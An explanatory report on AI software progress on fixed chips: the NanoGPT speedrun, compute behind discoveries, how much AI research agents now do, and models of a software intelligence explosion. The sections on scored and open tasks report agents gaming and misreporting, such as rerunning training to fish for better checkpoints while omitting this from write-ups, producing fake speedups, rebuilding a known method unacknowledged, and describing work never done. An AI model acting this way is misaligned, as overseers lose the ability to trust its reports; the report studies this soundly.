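A public contest shows software progress on fixed hardware. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100s. The target is the loss that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change almost anything about the model and the training method, but the rules as of early 2025 barred them from changing the training text, so the results exclude gains from better data.

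| Date | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word positions |
| October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Muon, a new rule for updating parameters |
| October 2024 | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | Several changes to the architecture and its starting values |
| November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | A faster library for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another |
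| 2026 | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | A large table of short phrases, a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | Hints looked up from 37 billion tokens of text |

Between January 2025 and the 39.9-second record, contestants set dozens of records, most of which cut the time by less than 3%. A few came from routine changes such as a new version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the 2025 improvements appeared only in the project's code, so surveys of research papers would miss them.

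The last record, described in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026), uses the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which token tends to follow each short sequence of tokens. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints. The table covers about 50 times as much text as the early 2025 record used for training, so much of the gain comes from using more data. That is legitimate when the hardware is fixed, but it may help much less with a large model that has already trained on that text.

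Overall, the time fell by a factor of 400 in 29 months. This isn't a measure of the rate of software progress, because the first records mostly brought an old recipe up to date, and contestants optimize for one loss target at one small size. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, calls the contest a useful model organism but notes that it misses scale-dependent effects and suffers from benchmark hacking. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale. He tested the October 2024 recipe on a model twelve times bigger, where it cut the cost from $576 to $233, a factor of 2.5, compared with about 3.5 on the small model. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.

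AI agents share credit with people for four of the main contest's records up to April 2026, each of which cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%. One agent, Station, also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but Brunborg's list of records does not include that time.

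Agents have done more on a separate track, where contestants may change only the optimizer, its settings and the model's starting values, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on this track for two weeks, and Claude Code lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The two agents used 14,000 H200 chip-hours for about 10,000 runs. People later reached 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best agent reached 2,726. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

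### How much compute the discoveries took

The speedrun's organizers chose to use eight chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute real innovations had needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of every training run in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

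The original transformer paper used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. All its reported experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of its top speed could do in about a day and a half. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and only need a short test. Some of those still need many chips, such as ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across a cluster and ran on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

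Barnett found that either limiting each research group to eight H100s or limiting total FLOP to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 discoveries. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Published experiments account for only part of the compute behind a discovery, though. Barnett's count leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea builds on, and later tests at large scale. These omissions can be large. Counting every failure, the agents on the optimizer track used 14,000 chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP at 30% of top speed. That is nearly 400 times the transformer paper's total, for a 2% reduction in training steps. Conversely, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize, so the compute they used is not the minimum that a discovery requires.

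Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s. Barnett's list also excludes post-training and anything that companies kept secret.

### Research on a small permitted cluster

Barnett thinks much of the research would still be possible under tight caps on compute, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Barnett's measure counts every idea equally, but Gundlach and colleagues find that a couple of ideas produced most of the gain.

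Researchers with a small cluster can find ideas whose advantage already shows at small scale. The transformer, for example, beat its rivals when trained on a machine slower than one modern chip. Such researchers may miss ideas that look useless until the model is large, and they can also draw wrong conclusions. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that put too much of the compute budget into model size and too little into training text, partly because they had derived it from small models. Within the range they tested, it did about as well as the better rule that replaced it in 2022, and the error wasted a lot of compute only at larger sizes.

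Even a cluster as small as eight H100s, running at 30% of top speed, could perform the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of Gundlach's 2023 scenario in about nine weeks. If the extrapolation is right, a group limited to eight chips could therefore get almost all of the transformer's scale-dependent advantage. However, it could not do dozens of runs that size to compare new ideas, or check whether an idea still works at 10²⁵ FLOP.

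Without training a model from scratch, a small group can download a capable one and experiment with fine-tuning or scaffolding, neither of which appears in Barnett's list or in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's review suggests that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would not have been worthwhile, but researchers under a cap imposed today would have much better models to work on. The dispute over whether scarce experiment compute would stop an acceleration is partly about how far such work could go without large tests. Nobody has published a good measurement of how fast post-training is improving.

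## How much AI research can AI systems do now?

People made nearly all of the discoveries described so far. AI companies now say that their own systems do much of this work, which can mean that AI writes the code, that it makes human researchers faster, or that it leads the research. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, if a researcher dictates every change to a coding agent, the agent writes all the code but may save the researcher no time. A researcher who works twice as fast with AI may still choose every experiment.

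### AI writes most of the code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing.

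The May figure counts lines that engineers merged into production code, the software the company runs. Anthropic's leaders already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so a looser definition may explain part of the rise by September. The practice extends beyond Anthropic. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems.

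Anthropic's staff disagree somewhat about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also repairs running systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days.

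The amount of code merged is a poor measure of how much research gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reports a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. If productivity had risen in proportion, the engineers would have become over five times as productive within a few months, and no other published measurement shows a jump like that. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck at the company.

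### AI makes researchers faster, but nobody knows by how much

The cleanest way to measure a speedup is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, and they took about 20% longer when they used AI. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why the larger trial failed. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The trial was missing tasks where developers expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably a lower bound.

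In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. The speedup probably overstates the gain in value, since AI lets people quickly do tasks that were not worth the time before. The answers may also be unreliable. Respondents estimated in hindsight that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the trial running that month found a slowdown, though among different people.

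In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that an internal staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

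Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much coding agents had increased a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and every standard economic model he tried implied that effective output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the value of code is a strong one.

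Another approach is to measure how fast the researchers' models improve, since they should improve faster if AI is speeding up the work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They compared how fast Claude's score on an index of many benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's overall judgment was that progress was "around twice" as fast, and it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

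Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, saying it could help competitors.

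Even a firm estimate of the acceleration would not show that AI caused it. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, while giving other factors a larger role in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

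Labor here includes the work of AI systems. Four times the labor on the same compute gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the progress, so the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is compatible with METR's doubling. But a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts that growth in compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. A company under a compute cap would lose the acceleration that came from the extra chips.

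Anthropic's own estimates were in the same range. In its public August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next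 generation of AI.

### Agents do well when the task has a score

An agent can lead research fairly well when a program can grade every attempt. The agent changes something, reads the score, keeps the change if the score improved, and tries again. The optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun works this way, and most of the results that companies advertise come from the same process.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these speedups depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Comparing the models with each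 other and with the human researcher is more informative than the size of any one speedup.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has found small efficiency gains that need no new chips. It has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers.

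In July 2026 the startup Weco announced that one agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and had beaten a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of such projects, notes that Weco's system, AIDE², also produced fake speedups, and that Weco claims only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement. The review concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions not to cheat. In all the projects it covers, people still set the goals, tests and budgets.

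According to the same article, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" on schedule. Its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July, OpenAI had said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Luna's 81-page system card, which describes its testing, does not mention this.

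The most ambitious result of this kind concerns an open problem in AI safety. The problem is whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours with about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it may have been fitted to the test.

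### Agents do poorly on open questions

Inventing a training method is harder to reduce to a score, although the finished method can still be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The human inventors of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes, had done the same. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about what eight GPUs provide in 16 days.

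Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and without the gains that Epoch AI ruled out of scope, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 even noted that the only point of its extra runs was to "fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely touched on them. Sol's write-up left them out. Anyone relying on these agents would have to check all their work, which would use up much of the time the agents save.

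Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

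This is a single, demanding task. SDPO is a published success, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found something as good. The result shows that these agents fall short of a good paper, which is harder to match than an ordinary week of research.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that came with no score to improve. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has drifted beyond what a model for tabular data can handle. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 got the research question, six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded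 the agent's papers like conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the program that ran the model. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

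The agents' failures came from poor judgment. They proposed hypotheses close to the human authors' initial ones, then dropped them after small tests on handmade or synthetic data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

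The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. The low scores are still credible, because the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting either paper. Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents often started with an exciting claim and withdrew it when the evidence did not support it.

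A larger test from October 2026 covers physics, chemistry and other computational sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists propose 15 follow-ups to existing papers and list what each would have to achieve. Nine agents wrote 135 papers with no time limit. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that had not been done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. Astra was also the judge, which makes its lead hard to trust.

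### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

These ratings are weak evidence, since a Claude model that fails to notice a badly designed experiment while running it will probably also miss the flaw when rating it. The record of a project may also consist largely of the agent's own notes and summaries, and Epoch AI's test showed how misleading those can be. If Claude writes a confident account of who decided what, a rater that reads only that account cannot correct any errors in it.

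An earlier Anthropic test gives some idea of how AI judges behave. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge does not simply prefer Claude. But the win rate depends heavily on which moments are chosen, and in the published figures no human expert checked which suggestions were better.

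The rise from under 1% to 26% is more believable than the 26% figure itself. A rater with a constant bias would have had it in February too, so if the method stayed the same, something changed. Having people blindly rate a sample of the same projects would help to settle the true figure.

The figure can also be roughly right without contradicting the failed papers, because much of a company's research and development is nothing like writing a conference paper. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas like the transformer come years apart. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of a decade's efficiency gains to two ideas. Kirgis and colleagues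 say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. The answer matters a great deal because agents are weakest at that kind of research.

### Which steps are automated, and how fast that has changed

Of the five steps in the research cycle, agents now handle writing the code and running small experiments, and people mostly review the work. Agents can propose sensible ideas, but they are bad at judging which ideas deserve more work and whether a result is real. People still choose the problems, decide which ideas get a large test and approve what goes into the next model. None of the experiments above gave an agent control of a large training run, the step that uses the most chips, so there is little public evidence on how well an agent would manage it.

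A single percentage for the whole cycle hides this unevenness. Epoch AI has published a first attempt at a more detailed measure, a list of more than sixty tasks in a leading company's research workflow, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. For the best Claude model, this length was about four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and about 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published papers to reproduce the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

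Measurement is falling behind AI systems' abilities. METR said Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, but was near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests of open-ended research are still far from their limit, but they are slow and need experts to grade them. Anthropic had already released Opus 5 by the time Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Claude Opus 4.8.

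## Could AI systems speed up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". The version relevant to a fixed compute budget is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays the same.

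Research agents cannot yet improve AI systems on their own, since people still choose the problems and judge the results. Most models of the process therefore project what would happen if an AI system could do all of AI research.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of such a system.

1. The copies do research and find a way to run their own model with half the compute.
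2. The same chips now run 2,000 copies, which do twice as much research per month.
3. The larger team finds the next improvement, and the chips run more copies again.

A gain in training efficiency instead lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, so each copy does better research.

Diminishing returns counteract this effect, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought gives a toy example in which one agent writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two agents. If the second doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The pace stays the same if the second doubling takes four papers, exactly twice as many as the first.

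### The condition for acceleration

The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If S is the level of software and H is all the research done so far, then

S ∝ H^r

The growth rate of S is therefore r times the growth rate of H. H grows by the current research effort, E, so its growth rate is E/H. On fixed chips the number of agents is proportional to S, and so is E. Turning the first formula around gives H ∝ S^(1/r). Putting these together,

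growth rate of S ∝ S / S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant exponential rate.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 that factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time. With r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each takes about 35% longer. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of one month.

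| Total software gain | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32× | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 54 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000× | 1,097 | 20 | 8.3 |

With r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to 1 + 0.89 + 0.89² + …, or about 9.2 months. The formula implies that software would be infinitely good by then, but a fixed stock of chips does a fixed number of operations per second, and every task needs some minimum number of operations. No software will make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. As software nears such a limit, r must fall to zero, and the acceleration ends earlier, when r drops below 1. Nobody knows where the limit is, but Forethought sees no reason for it to lie just above human ability.

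Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. With r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in the first ten months, which Forethought very roughly compares to a year of current progress from hardware and software combined.

### Estimates of r

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so it can be estimated while people still do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that the compute needed for a fixed task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms gives an estimate for r of 1.07. His main evidence for the first figure is the fall in the compute needed to run models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. That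 compute bears directly on how many agents a set of chips can run.

Most other estimates come from Epoch AI researchers, who compared training efficiency or similar measures with the number of people working in a field. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected several of these estimates in a March 2025 Forethought report, and Tadepalli lists some newer ones.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
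|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.3–1.4 | 0.7–2.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out post-training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. It then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more compute every year, which let them run more experiments and find methods that work only at large scale.

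The result also depends heavily on which estimate of software progress goes into the ratio. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, r exceeds 1 only if software improves more than 2.4-fold a year. Patel and Han's controlled experiments found 1.57-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.5, and those by Gundlach and colleagues found 2.1-fold, which gives 0.9. The original 3-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues gives 1.3, and Ho's 2026 guess of 10-fold gives 2.7. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

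Research effort is just as hard to measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that one set of estimates measures it by counting the distinct authors who published papers in a field. A count that leaves out neighboring fields gives the wrong r unless those fields grew at the same rate. Company headcounts include people who do no research, and they leave out AI labor, which has grown enormously. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They assume that total research effort triples every year. Combining that with Tadepalli's rate of software progress gives an r of 0.84, so a reasonable change of proxy can change the prediction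 from an explosion to a slowdown.

How quickly progress accelerates depends not only on r but also on how much the pace rises when the number of researchers doubles. Chan and colleagues take average values from three areas of AI, which imply an r of about 1.4, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. But their figures also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. Most models assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by only 1.5, as Forethought assumes, the same r gives a tenfold speed-up after about three years.

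### The Forethought simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress the loop would produce before it hit a limit. It starts when a company deploys a system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the company gets no more chips, and people never pause the work to check it. The rule for each step is

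next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The new term, p, says how strongly the pace responds to extra labor. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the labor raises the pace by only 23%, partly because of duplicated work and partly because the compute for experiments stays the same. Each doubling of software also lowers r by a constant amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

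| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response to extra labor, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible gain before the limit | 10⁶× | 10¹¹× | 10¹⁶× |

Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting the image recognition estimate of 1.4 several times, each time by rough judgment. They doubled it to account for better abilities, then raised it to 4 for post-training. Next, they lowered it to 3 for the lack of new experiment compute, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer reach new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because software would already be closer to its limit.

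How far training efficiency could improve before reaching a limit is even more speculative. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, and the simulation assumes that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore be a gain of about 10,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden allow for a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, partly because a brain receives very little data relative to its number of connections. The largest gain they found in Epoch AI's records was about 100-fold in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

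They measure the results in years of progress at the recent pace, counting hardware and software together. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, compressing three years of progress into one with fixed hardware takes six years' worth of software gains.

| Progress compressed | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

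The feedback loop has little effect on the simulation's 57% chance of six years of software gains in one year. Those gains require a sixfold pace, and about 60% of the assumed initial speed-ups are larger than that, so the simulation would give nearly the same answer if the pace jumped once and then stayed constant. The loop matters more for short bursts. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21%, about half the simulated figure.

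The initial speed-up deserves as much attention as r, and the evidence for its size is thin. In a survey of five researchers, estimates of the speed-up in total progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple economic model gives a speed-up of 15 times for software progress. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than most of their methods suggested, and they say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

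### Work that people still have to do

Both Forethought reports start from the point where AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when some tasks still need people. The tasks depend on one another, so a team that writes code a thousand times faster still has to wait for whoever decides what to build. Under his preferred assumption about how well progress on one task makes up for delay on another, unlimited agents could raise research output at most sixfold if they could do half the tasks. If they could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold.

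In this model, acceleration therefore requires that agents run on less compute and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency also fails, because the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, and both returns have to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above, and the return for automation is 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion because the inputs are too uncertain.

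The estimate for automation is probably too optimistic. It uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person. On that assumption, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at engineering and badly at judging which ideas to pursue. If such judgments stay hard for AI, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than estimated.

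Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. If the company's researchers became four times as productive over that period, as they reported, each point raised productivity by about 9% on average. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the average gain was probably lower. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

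The loop of AI systems improving themselves could also start and then stall. If AI speeds up only one part of a process, the other parts eventually take up nearly all the time. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine shortened Gemini's training only slightly. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's top speed can at most become twice as fast.

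### The need for new data

Models learn from data, and better software does not automatically supply more of it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that already know more than they do. Past progress suggests that data could be a limit. In Patel and Han's experiments, better training text helped more than better training recipes. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering out bad text probably gives only a one-time gain.

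The main reply is that models can produce some of their own data. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, have a program check the answers, and train on the correct ones. AI systems could also design the problems and the checks. AI research suits this method unusually well because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

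If the reply is right, a shortage of data would limit what the loop produces more than the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which agents keep getting better at making AI more efficient but improve much more slowly at medicine or management. Runaway software improvement would still be possible on permitted chips, but it would affect the rest of the world less. Producing data also uses compute, and the simulation does not count that compute separately.

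### The time it takes to train a new model

The formula for S assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. But many improvements help only after the developer trains a new model, and the largest training runs now take three months or more. In the r = 1.2 case above, by contrast, software doubles about every three days once it has improved a millionfold.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models the loop as a series of separate rounds. He proves that software can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero length fast enough. If the rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but software never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the rounds could become arbitrarily short.

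The delay slows the acceleration considerably but does not stop it. With r = 1.2 and the same initial agents as before, but with improvements taking effect only every three months, when a new model is ready, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 months instead of 6. The gain per model rises from about 3-fold in the first round to about 25-fold in the eighth, after which software is 8 million times better than at the start, unless a physical limit stops the process sooner.

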